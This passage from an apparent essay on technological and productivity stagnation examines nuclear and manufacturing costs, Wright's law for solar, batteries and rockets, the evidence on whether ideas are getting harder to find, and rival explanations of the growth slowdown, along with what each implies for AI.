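Nuclear power was the most obvious candidate to continue Hall's curve. Reactors that American utilities began in the mid-1960s typically took five or six years to build. Those still under construction in 1979, when the Three Mile Island plant had a partial meltdown, often took more than ten years, and many cost several times as much per kilowatt after adjusting for inflation. Regulators changed the rules during construction, so crews had to redo finished work. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years each and together cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

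France ordered standard reactor designs in large batches through one state-owned utility, and its costs rose far less steeply in the 1970s and 1980s. It then built almost no reactors for years. The reactor it started at Flamanville in 2007, which used a new design, took 17 years to reach the grid and cost four times its budget.

South Korea never stopped building reactors, and its utility kept to a few designs and a stable group of suppliers. The utility reported that costs per kilowatt fell over several decades, though its figures exclude interest and may understate the true cost. But Korean firms have also built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, in about eight years each.

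Physical limits can't explain the American increase, because all three countries used broadly the same technology. France once built reactors quickly but later failed to, which suggests that the skill of building them depends on steady practice.

### Manufacturing output per hour

American factories raised their output per hour by only about 1 percent in total between 2007 and 2019. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives these growth rates:

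| Period | Manufacturing output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1987 to 2026 | 2.0 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 0.1 |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 0.3 |

These averages imply that growth between 1987 and 2007 was about 3.7 percent a year. So growth in manufacturing did collapse, but some 35 years after the stagnation is supposed to have begun. Manufacturing has also fallen behind the rest of the economy. Output per hour in business outside farming has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019.

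*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly all of manufacturing's TFP growth since 1987, and its later disappearance, to the makers of computers and electronics. Apart from a few years in the early 2000s, the rest of manufacturing had almost no measured TFP growth in that period. TFP in the computer and electronics industry grew by about 8 percent a year until 2009. Because the industry produced roughly a tenth of manufacturing output, this added about 0.8 percentage points a year to the whole sector's growth. The industry's TFP growth then fell to 1.2 percent a year, and its share of manufacturing output dropped from 12.3 percent in 2000 to 5.5 percent in 2023. These findings support Thiel's contrast between atoms and bits better than the headline figures do, because manufacturing's earlier growth came largely from computing.

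The deflator is again the weak point. Atalay and co-authors compared official measures of the prices consumers pay and the prices producers charge. Televisions are the extreme case. The quality-adjusted consumer index for televisions fell by 15.4 percent a year between 1997 and 2023, to less than 2 percent of its starting level. The producer index for audio and video equipment fell by only 1.1 percent a year, to about three quarters of its starting level. Some of the gap arises because the producer index covers more products, but consumer prices for those products also fell quickly.

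The researchers think the consumer index is more accurate because statisticians put more work into it. The statisticians estimate the value of individual features, such as screen size, for 36 of the 273 basic categories of consumer goods and services, but for only three categories of producer prices. Retailers' margins rose slightly, so the difference between the two indexes did not come from shops accepting lower margins.

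Correcting producer prices for quality improvements raises manufacturing TFP growth by 0.65 percentage points a year. This is smaller than the gap in prices because factories also buy parts and machines whose quality the statistics understate. The correction is largest for computers and electronics, at 5.5 points. Even without them, the corrected productivity index ends at about 118, while the uncorrected one stays between 100 and 107, according to NBER's *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity*, which summarises an earlier version of the study.

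American factories have therefore probably kept improving since 2009. But the correction does not explain why that improvement slowed, because the error was slightly larger before 2009 than after.

### Wright's law and solar power

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a fixed percentage each time total production doubled. This pattern, known as Wright's law, has the formula

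C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b determines how fast costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* reports a drop of about a fifth for every doubling of the world's solar capacity, which makes 2^(−b) equal to 0.8 and b about 0.32.

Suppose a panel costs $1.00 per watt when the world has installed 1 gigawatt. At 2 gigawatts it costs $0.80, at 4 gigawatts $0.64, and after ten doublings, at 1,024 gigawatts, about $0.11. The first doubling saves 20 cents per watt and requires 1 gigawatt of new panels, while the tenth saves less than 3 cents per watt and requires 512 gigawatts.

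Moore's law relates improvement to time, as Our World in Data points out, while Wright's law relates it to production. The two look alike as long as production grows exponentially. The world had about 2,400 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025 and had added more than 500 that year. If it kept adding 500 a year, the next doubling would take about five years and the one after that almost ten. The fall in prices would slow from about 4.5 percent a year to 2.3 percent, even if Wright's law still held. Some of the correlation between production and price also exists because cheaper panels attract more buyers.

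Solar modules exported from China cost $0.108 per watt in late August 2026 (pv magazine, *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure*, 2026). Prices don't fall smoothly. They jumped in early 2026, when traders were preparing for China to remove an export tax rebate (pv magazine, *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December*, 2026). Trade policy matters even more for buyers in the United States, who paid $0.28 per watt in November 2025 (PV Tech, *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November*), about three times the Chinese export price.

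A complete solar farm cost $691 per kilowatt in 2024, 87 percent less than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported by pv magazine. At the Chinese export price, the modules would make up only about a sixth of that, so further savings have to come mostly from frames, wiring, labour, permits and finance.

This may already be slowing the decline. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new solar farms at $44 per megawatt-hour, the same as in 2024, and describes renewable costs as stabilising after more than a decade of steep declines. Equipment got cheaper in 2025, but IRENA finds that higher financing costs and slightly lower output per panel offset the savings.

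### Batteries and rockets

Lithium-ion battery packs cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, head of clean transport at the research firm BloombergNEF. In 2026 the price rose to $117, only the second annual increase in the series. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 price at $111, which makes the increase 5 percent, and the fall since 2010 at 92 percent after inflation. That fall averages about 15 percent a year.

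In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, Kothari attributes the increase to tariffs, changes in Chinese taxes and strong demand for batteries that store electricity for the grid and for data centres. Prices rose by 16 percent in North America and fell by 4 percent in Europe. BloombergNEF expects prices to start falling again, but more slowly than before. Because tariffs and taxes contributed to the increase, one year of higher prices is weak evidence that battery technology has stopped improving.

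The cost of reaching orbit fell later and more suddenly. The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, cost roughly $54,000 for each kilogram it could carry, which by most estimates was more than the Saturn V rocket that had sent astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has a list price of about $70 million and can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit when its first stage lands for reuse, or roughly $4,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, while the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. SpaceX has kept some of the savings, raising its list price several times as its own costs fell.

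For about forty years, launch costs were as good an example of stagnation as Concorde. But engineers had not exhausted the possibilities of rockets by 2005, as became clear within ten years.

### Driverless taxis and industrial robots

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas by early 2026, up from 250,000 in April 2025. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Both services are growing fast but are still small compared with Uber, which handled about 270 million trips a week in 2025, counting deliveries. Waymo calculates that in 127 million miles of driving, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places.

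Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, and had about 4.7 million in use. But annual installations had hardly changed since 2022, so there is no sign yet of the rapid growth that some forecasters expect once AI can direct robots. China installed more than half of the 2024 total and the United States about 34,000, so American productivity figures are a poor guide to what the newest factories can do.

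### Counting revolutions

These exceptions bear on Crawford's argument that earlier periods had several technological revolutions at once, while the period since 1970 has had only one. He sorts technology into six fields: manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and information. Between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, advances in chemistry, electromagnetism and microbiology transformed all six. Since then, he says, only information has changed as fundamentally. The closest candidates he finds in other fields are the shipping container, which did not improve passenger travel, and genetic engineering, which had not yet fulfilled its promise.

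Crawford argues that innovation narrowed when inventors moved on to computers, because they had previously advanced on several fronts at once. He used to find the opposite view persuasive: every technology matures, inventors turned to computers once electricity and engines were largely finished, and calling the economy stagnant "except for computers" leaves out the field where progress was happening. Computers do improve factories and aircraft, but steam and electricity also had such indirect effects, in addition to their direct ones.

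Crawford's own history complicates the count. He attributes the first Industrial Revolution, from the 1700s to the mid-1800s, mainly to two advances, mechanisation and the steam engine. By that standard, one or two revolutions at a time is normal, and the century before 1970 is the exception. This agrees with Gordon's view that that century was unusually strong, and it makes the recent record look less like a failure.

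Recent technologies may also seem minor because most of their effects haven't arrived yet. Solar panels supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2024, so a count of major technologies made that year would reasonably have left them out, just as a count made in 1900 would have left out the car. Solar power, batteries and reusable rockets could bring the total for the present period to three or four, but most of their effect on ordinary life is still to come. Crawford's description of progress as narrower seems right for the years from 1970 to about 2010.

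### Speed, safety and price

Much depends on which measure of a technology one chooses. Air travel looks stagnant by speed and impressive by almost everything else.

| Measure of air travel | Around 1970 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | about 600 mph | about 560 mph |
| Passenger's risk of death per flight, worldwide | 1 in 350,000 (1968–77) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–22) |
| Fuel burned by new jets for the same traffic | 100 | 59 (2019) |
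| US domestic fare per mile, after inflation | 100 (1978) | about 50 |

A passenger's risk of dying on a flight halved about every nine years, which is exponential progress in the physical world. But a large percentage improvement can be worth less than it sounds. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million, the fall in risk is worth about $28 per passenger per flight. Halving a six-hour flight would be worth $120 to a passenger who values an hour at $40, if the fare stayed the same. Concorde's fares were higher, and most travellers chose cheaper, slower flights.

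Flying has become safer and cheaper since 1970, but it was also becoming safer and cheaper before then, so this alone doesn't refute the stagnation hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing the same measure across both periods, which is possible with American road deaths. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 24 in 1921 to 4.7 in 1970 and 1.2 in 2024. That is a drop of about 80 percent in the first half-century and 75 percent in the second, so road safety improved at nearly the same percentage rate in both.

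The first jets burned more fuel per seat than the last large propeller airliners, so before 1970 airlines were giving up efficiency to gain speed. After fuel became expensive, they asked manufacturers for efficiency instead. Part of the apparent stagnation in air travel comes from this change in what airlines wanted, which looks like a loss on a chart of cruising speeds.

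## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Progress in aircraft, reactors and house building slowed for reasons specific to each field. But if Cowen's low-hanging-fruit explanation is right, each further advance should take more work in every field, regardless of what regulators or customers want.

Economists examine this explanation with an identity:

growth = research productivity × research effort

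Growth is the yearly percentage improvement in a technology, or in the TFP of a whole economy. Research effort is the number of people working on improvements. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year, and a generation later the same improvement takes 10,000 researchers. Research productivity has then fallen by 90 percent, even though the technology is improving at the same rate.

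The identity is true by definition, because economists calculate research productivity by dividing growth by effort. It becomes a testable claim if we assume that research productivity stays constant. A fixed number of researchers could then keep a technology growing exponentially forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. Paul Romer made this assumption in an influential 1990 model of growth, partly because it simplified the mathematics.

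In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the idea that more researchers bring faster economic growth fits the twentieth century badly. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, with no comparable rise in growth. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for The Roots of Progress, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who calculated that if research productivity had stayed constant, having 25 times as many researchers as in 1930 should have raised American economic growth from about 2 percent a year to 50 percent.

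### How much more research the same growth takes

Jones and three other economists later wrote the best-known study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They compared growth with research effort in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. They first circulated the results in late 2016, and most of their data end around 2015.

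To measure effort, they usually divided research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of such graduates the money could have hired. The advantage over counting heads is that if a growing industry has to hire less talented researchers and pays them less, they count for less.

Chips are the clearest case because Moore's law describes such steady growth. The rate is 41 percent a year, or 35 percent with continuous compounding, which is the figure Bloom and colleagues use. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of about 40 makers of chips and chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014 that effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The size of the fall depends on whose research one counts. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives a factor of 8, and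 Intel's spending alone gives a factor of 347, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

The researchers compared growth in American crop yields per acre with public and private spending on better seeds and on protection from pests and weeds. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort on corn and soybeans rose much faster than their yields. Cotton was an exception, with rising research productivity.

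For medicine, Bloom and co-authors measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials, because nobody records spending on each disease over such a long period. They measured results by the years of life saved as death rates fell. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. However, the productivity of cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so productivity in a field can rise before it falls.

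| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
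| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Listed firms, by sales growth | three decades from 1980 | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold |

The last row comes from 469 American firms that reported research spending. Research productivity fell at 88 percent of them. The sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, which could bias the result, but research productivity fell by a similar amount when Bloom and co-authors relaxed this rule.

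Research productivity in the economy as a whole halved about every 13 years, which suggests that new technologies have not fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones. The case studies alone could not show this, because each technology may run into diminishing returns while inventors keep opening up new ones, as electricity followed steam. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects the rise in research effort, and less than a factor of 2 comes from slower TFP growth.

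### Why harder ideas do not by themselves stop growth

Economists describe the relation between effort and progress with an idea production function:

g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort and A is the current level of technology. The constant θ (theta) covers everything else that makes research more or less fruitful. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, and if it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Romer assumes that β is zero.

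β might be positive for several reasons. If research resembles a random search, a new design is worth having only if it beats the best existing one, and that becomes less likely as the best one improves. Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. But earlier discoveries also supply better instruments and methods, which lower β and could make it negative.

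The long-run growth rate follows from the equation in two steps. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. The term S^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, because A itself grows at the rate g. The growth rate of g is therefore λn − βg. For growth to be steady this must be zero, which gives

g = λn / β

Growth can thus continue indefinitely, however large β is, as long as research effort keeps growing. If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort growing 4.5 percent a year sustains technological growth of 1.5 percent a year. The table starts from this case and changes only the growth rate of research effort.

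| Growth of effort, percent a year | Effort after 50 years | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 50 years | Long-run growth | Technology level after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 times | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5 times |
| 4.5 | 9.5 times | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| 1.5 | 2.1 times | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.6 times |
| 0 | unchanged | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0 | 1.5 times |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but growth still speeds up in the top row. In the third row, the number of researchers doubles over 50 years, but growth halves. Even if research effort stops growing, technology still improves by half over 50 years, though more and more slowly.

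The equation also explains why chips can improve so fast while their research productivity falls so quickly. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology, which gives about 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. At these values, keeping up the pace after a doubling takes only about 15 percent more researchers for chip density, but more than ten times as many for TFP. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because density doubled more than 20 times.

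These estimates assume that λ is 1. A lower value would make β smaller, because some of the extra researchers would have duplicated others' work. But duplication alone can't explain the record, because with β at zero and λ at three quarters, 18 times the effort would still have raised the growth of chip density almost ninefold.

Chip makers have kept paying for the extra effort. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip had 208 billion in 2024, a doubling every two years. But Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon in one package, which adds transistors without making them smaller, so the count somewhat overstates recent progress.

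### Drug approvals per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards because the trend is the opposite of Moore's law.

The decline has since stopped. In an online appendix, Bloom and colleagues (2019) divided US drug approvals by the effective number of researchers and found that this ratio fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007. By 2014, approvals had recovered enough that the ratio was 5-fold below its 1970 level. The US Food and Drug Administration approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Companies' research spending also rose steeply, so approvals per dollar seem to have levelled off rather than returned to their old level.

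It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to scarce ideas. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, most of which are now cheap, just as a new pop song would struggle if everyone could get the Beatles' records free and never tired of them. Scannell and co-authors called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, and it is an example of the low-hanging-fruit mechanism. But they also blamed regulators who became more cautious after each scandal, and Dourado's complaint about the cost of clinical trials applies here too. Rival firms may also waste money by repeating each other's failures, which would lower λ without changing β.

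The recovery is also ambiguous. Around half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, where trials are often smaller and fewer patients benefit, but a count of approvals gives each of these drugs the same weight as a new treatment for high blood pressure.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published evidence in *Nature* that science had become less original. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it but not the older work it relied on, since it has apparently made that work obsolete. If later papers cite the older work too, the paper has built on an existing line of research and scores close to −1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. The average score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

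The average paper became less disruptive because the number of ordinary papers grew. Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) notes that the number of highly disruptive papers held steady over the decades. Research productivity still fell, since far more scientists were working by the end of that period. But the steady number suggests that the supply of breakthroughs is constant.

Part of the trend comes from faulty data. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found many database entries that list no references. No later paper can be counted as citing references that the database doesn't list, so these entries automatically score 1. They are most common in the early years, often because the references are missing from old records. Park and co-authors had mistakenly left these entries out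 of their charts of the scores but kept them in the calculation. Holst and co-authors attributed the decline to the shrinking share of such entries.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk repeated the analysis with their critics' data, measure and exclusions, and still found a significant decline. *Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that the remaining decline is large.

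By then the critics had made their title more cautious, claiming only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. So there was probably a decline, but a smaller one than reported in 2023. Even that would be weak evidence about ideas, because the score depends on citation habits. Reference lists have grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite something on a paper's list, and this tends to lower the paper's score.

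### Whether an idea adds a percentage or a fixed amount

In the most thorough critique of the case studies, *Issues with Bloom et al's “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the fall in research productivity for chips depends on defining an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort.

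Bloom and colleagues accept that their unit is a convention, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The convention is sensible for chips, because an extra 2,300 transistors would have doubled the capacity of a 1971 processor but would make no noticeable difference to a modern one.

Guzey and co-authors object more convincingly that the unit changes from one study to the next. Bloom and co-authors measure percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life added for medicine, reasoning that life expectancy has tended to rise by constant amounts. But crop yields also rose by roughly constant amounts. If researchers choose the unit that makes past progress look steady, any rise in effort will appear as a fall in research productivity. Guzey and co-authors calculate that if each extra year of life takes more ideas than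 the last, the productivity of medical research rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

The objection matters less for crops and the whole economy, where growth was slow, than for chips, where growth was explosive and changing the unit reverses the result. If corn yields rise by the same number of bushels every year while research effort rises fivefold, each researcher adds about a fifth as many bushels as before. American TFP has risen by about the same amount each year since 1930, according to Philippon, while research effort rose 23-fold. Measured in fixed amounts, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of about 23.

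Guzey and co-authors also doubt that studies of single technologies can settle the question. A similar study a century ago would have examined vacuum tubes or mechanical gears and missed the transistor. The remaining evidence, for the whole economy, relies on TFP, which they reject as a measure of innovation. Their distrust is partly justified, because TFP also reflects recessions, management and misallocated resources. Research productivity for the economy is a residual calculated from TFP, which is itself a residual, so anything that slows growth makes researchers look less productive. Bloom and colleagues also concede that if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, the search for entirely new ones could be as productive as ever, though they consider this unlikely in a growing economy.

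### Counting research by what it costs

Research spending is a doubtful measure of research effort. It pays for equipment, trials and paperwork as well as thinking. The economy-wide measure also includes spending on software, books, music and films. Companies may do more research just to defend their market position, which raises spending without adding much to growth.

The estimates also depend on the choice of wage. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less exceptional, so graduates' average pay would have risen more slowly than the pay of people talented enough to do research. Dividing research spending by that average would then exaggerate the number of researchers. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster, the estimated annual decline in research productivity shrank from 5.3 to 4.1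 percent for the economy and from 6.8 to 5.8 percent for chips.

Counts of people are a better check because they don't depend on wages. The number of full-time researchers in the United States rose about as fast as the spending measure. In OECD countries it rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and about 2015. Research effort has therefore grown, though probably by less than the longest series implies, because research budgets in the 1930s rarely included the inventors who worked in garages and on factory floors.

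### Patents and growth at American firms

Bloom and co-authors infer the number of ideas from growth, so they can't distinguish a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of seed companies that develop better varieties which farmers are slow to adopt. Yields would stall, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that plant breeders had run out of ideas.

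In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They linked American patents to confidential census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, then asked whether research still leads to patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but they fell among companies listed on the stock market, which may be why earlier studies reported a decline. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 percent more in the 2010s.

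Firms may now be patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back, but ended above their starting level. The link between patents and growth also did not weaken, as it should have if patents had become trivial. Firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points more between 2012 and 2017. These correlations don't show that patenting caused the growth, since a thriving firm may both patent more and sell more.

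The part of growth that the firms had in common, and that their own patents did not predict, has fallen since the early 1990s. Fort and co-authors therefore do not find that firms now get less growth from their own patents. They suggest that firms may benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because very large companies keep rivals from using them. Asterisk argues more broadly that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms, and cites research in which less productive firms gained market share.

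The disagreement with Bloom and co-authors is smaller than the two titles suggest. Romer assumed that each researcher adds a constant percentage to the stock of knowledge, so patents per researcher should rise in proportion to that stock. The US Patent Office issued patent number 4,000,000 in 1976 and number 10,000,000 in 2018. If patent numbers are a fair guide, the stock of ideas grew 2.5-fold while patents per research dollar grew 1.5-fold, so each dollar's percentage addition to the stock fell by about 40 percent. By this rough calculation, percentage growth in ideas did become harder to achieve, but by far less than the eightfold fall in research productivity that Bloom and co-authors report for the economy between the 1960s and the 2000s.

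Patents also show a version of Thiel's contrast between atoms and bits. Manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, when firms in information industries, such as software and telecommunications, had 37 percent. The shift is partly due to how firms are classified, since some manufacturers had only moved their factories abroad and kept their designers at home. But the total number of patents could easily stay high while patents for physical products declined.

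### How much of the slowdown harder ideas can explain

In most fields that economists have measured, keeping up the same percentage growth has taken more and more research. Regulation cannot be the whole reason, because this is true even of chips, which governments regulate lightly. The evidence is much weaker for the popular claim that researchers have fewer good ideas than earlier generations did. Patents per research dollar have held up, and so has the number of disruptive papers, though the citation data behind that finding are disputed.

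The growing difficulty of finding ideas is also a poor explanation for the timing of the slowdown. In the idea production function, difficulty rises with the level of technology, which changes gradually, so growth should also fall gradually. Gordon's figures for American TFP allow a rough test, assuming that growth in 1970 was at its average for the preceding half-century, 1.89 percent a year, and that β is 3.4. If research effort had kept growing by 4.3 percent a year, its average since the 1930s, TFP growth should have averaged about 1.6 percent from 1970 to 1994. If effort had stopped growing in 1970, TFP growth should still have averaged 1.1 percent. Gordon's figure for those years is 0.57 percent. Even with no growth in effort, β would have to be about 15 to produce a fall that steep. Some other influence must therefore have lowered growth in the 1970s or kept it unusually high before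 then.

Slower growth in research effort could partly explain the slowdown in more recent decades. The number of American scientists and engineers in research grew by about 4.4 percent a year between 1950 and 1987. In the OECD countries, China and Russia together, the number of researchers grew by about 3 percent a year between 1994 and 2015. The comparison is loose because the groups differ. Bloom and colleagues think that such a change may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown since about 2000. By the steady-state formula, a change of this size would eventually reduce the growth rate by about 30 percent.

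Over much longer periods, growth has sped up even though the easy discoveries came first. Romer noted that if American income per person had always grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to live on, so growth must once have been much slower. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* concludes that ideas have become harder to find, but people's ability to find them has generally improved faster, because there are more of them and they have better methods. Whether that continues depends on how fast research effort can grow, including any that AI supplies.

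## Other explanations of the slowdown and what each implies for AI

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas can't by itself account for the sudden drops in American productivity growth around 1973 and 2005. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) sets three tests for any explanation of the later drop. The cause must be large enough, start early enough, and operate in many countries, since nearly all rich economies slowed. Most explanations fit one of the two dates much better than the other, and AI could do more about some of the proposed causes than others.

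### Inventions that could happen only once

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) attributes the drop in the 1970s to the exhaustion of one exceptional group of inventions. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing all arrived between 1870 and 1900 and took about a century to have their full effect. By 1970 jets had replaced propeller airliners, the interstate highways were almost complete, and most household appliances were universal.

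Many of these improvements could happen only once. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and running water freed her from that work. Heating and air conditioning brought rooms to a steady 72 degrees Fahrenheit, where people wanted them to stay. Computers revived growth after 1996, but Gordon calculates that by 2012 the revival had made up for only about 13 percent of the output per hour lost to slower growth since 1972.

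The explanation fits the date well, but it doesn't show whether the economy is exhausted or, as Cowen believes, waiting for its next general-purpose technology. Gordon himself says the telegraph of 1844 brought by far the biggest increase in the speed of communication in history. Nobody could repeat that increase either, yet the inventions he admires most came afterwards.

Some of his examples are less final than others. Few people want warmer rooms, but many would like to travel faster, and the obstacles are fuel costs and noise. AI can add little where people already have what they want, but it could help where cost is the obstacle, or meet needs that earlier inventions hardly touched, such as slowing ageing. It would only partly relieve the exhaustion of discoveries, because searching faster doesn't increase the number there are to find.

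Gordon expects little from AI. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, which judged the technology of 2018, he calls the effect of robots and AI evolutionary because they replace workers slowly and in a minority of industries.

He also expects six "headwinds" to slow growth even if innovation continues at its earlier pace. He starts with growth in output per person of 1.8 percent a year and subtracts 0.2 points for retiring baby boomers and 0.2 for education levelling off. He then considers only the consumption of the bottom 99 percent of earners and subtracts 0.5 points for rising inequality, 0.2 for globalisation, 0.2 for energy taxes and 0.3 for repaying debt, which leaves growth of 0.2 percent a year.

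Gordon chose that last figure for "shock value", because it matches British growth between 1300 and 1700, and he says the exact numbers don't matter. Several of the headwinds affect who receives the gains more than how fast technology improves. AI could make up for retiring workers, but it could also increase inequality.

A bet with Erik Brynjolfsson tests Gordon's pessimism about the future. According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. By autumn 2026 it had grown by about 2.3 percent a year. For Gordon to win, growth would have to fall to about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

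### Rising schooling and a rising share of researchers

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) examines the sources of US growth in output per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
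| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Gains end once everyone has the most suitable job |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only while the population grows |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |

Average schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century. Each year of schooling makes a worker roughly 5 to 7 percent more productive, so the increase added about half a percentage point to annual growth. Talent was also put to better use, largely because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

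Only population growth could in principle continue forever. More people means more researchers, and everyone can use their discoveries. In the steady state of Jones's idea production function, income per person grows about a third as fast as the population, or about 0.3 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent. Fertility in rich countries is already too low to sustain even this growth without immigration.

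Jones describes the calculation as "back of the envelope". He assumes the ratio of one third, and he credits the rising share of researchers with whatever growth the other sources leave unexplained. The limits may also be far away, since only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research, and women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016.

The timing fits the later slowdown better than the earlier one. American schooling levelled off from the 1990s, and growth in the number of American researchers fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. But growth in the number of researchers hardly slowed in the OECD countries, China and Russia combined, so the effect depends on how much Chinese research adds to the world's new ideas.

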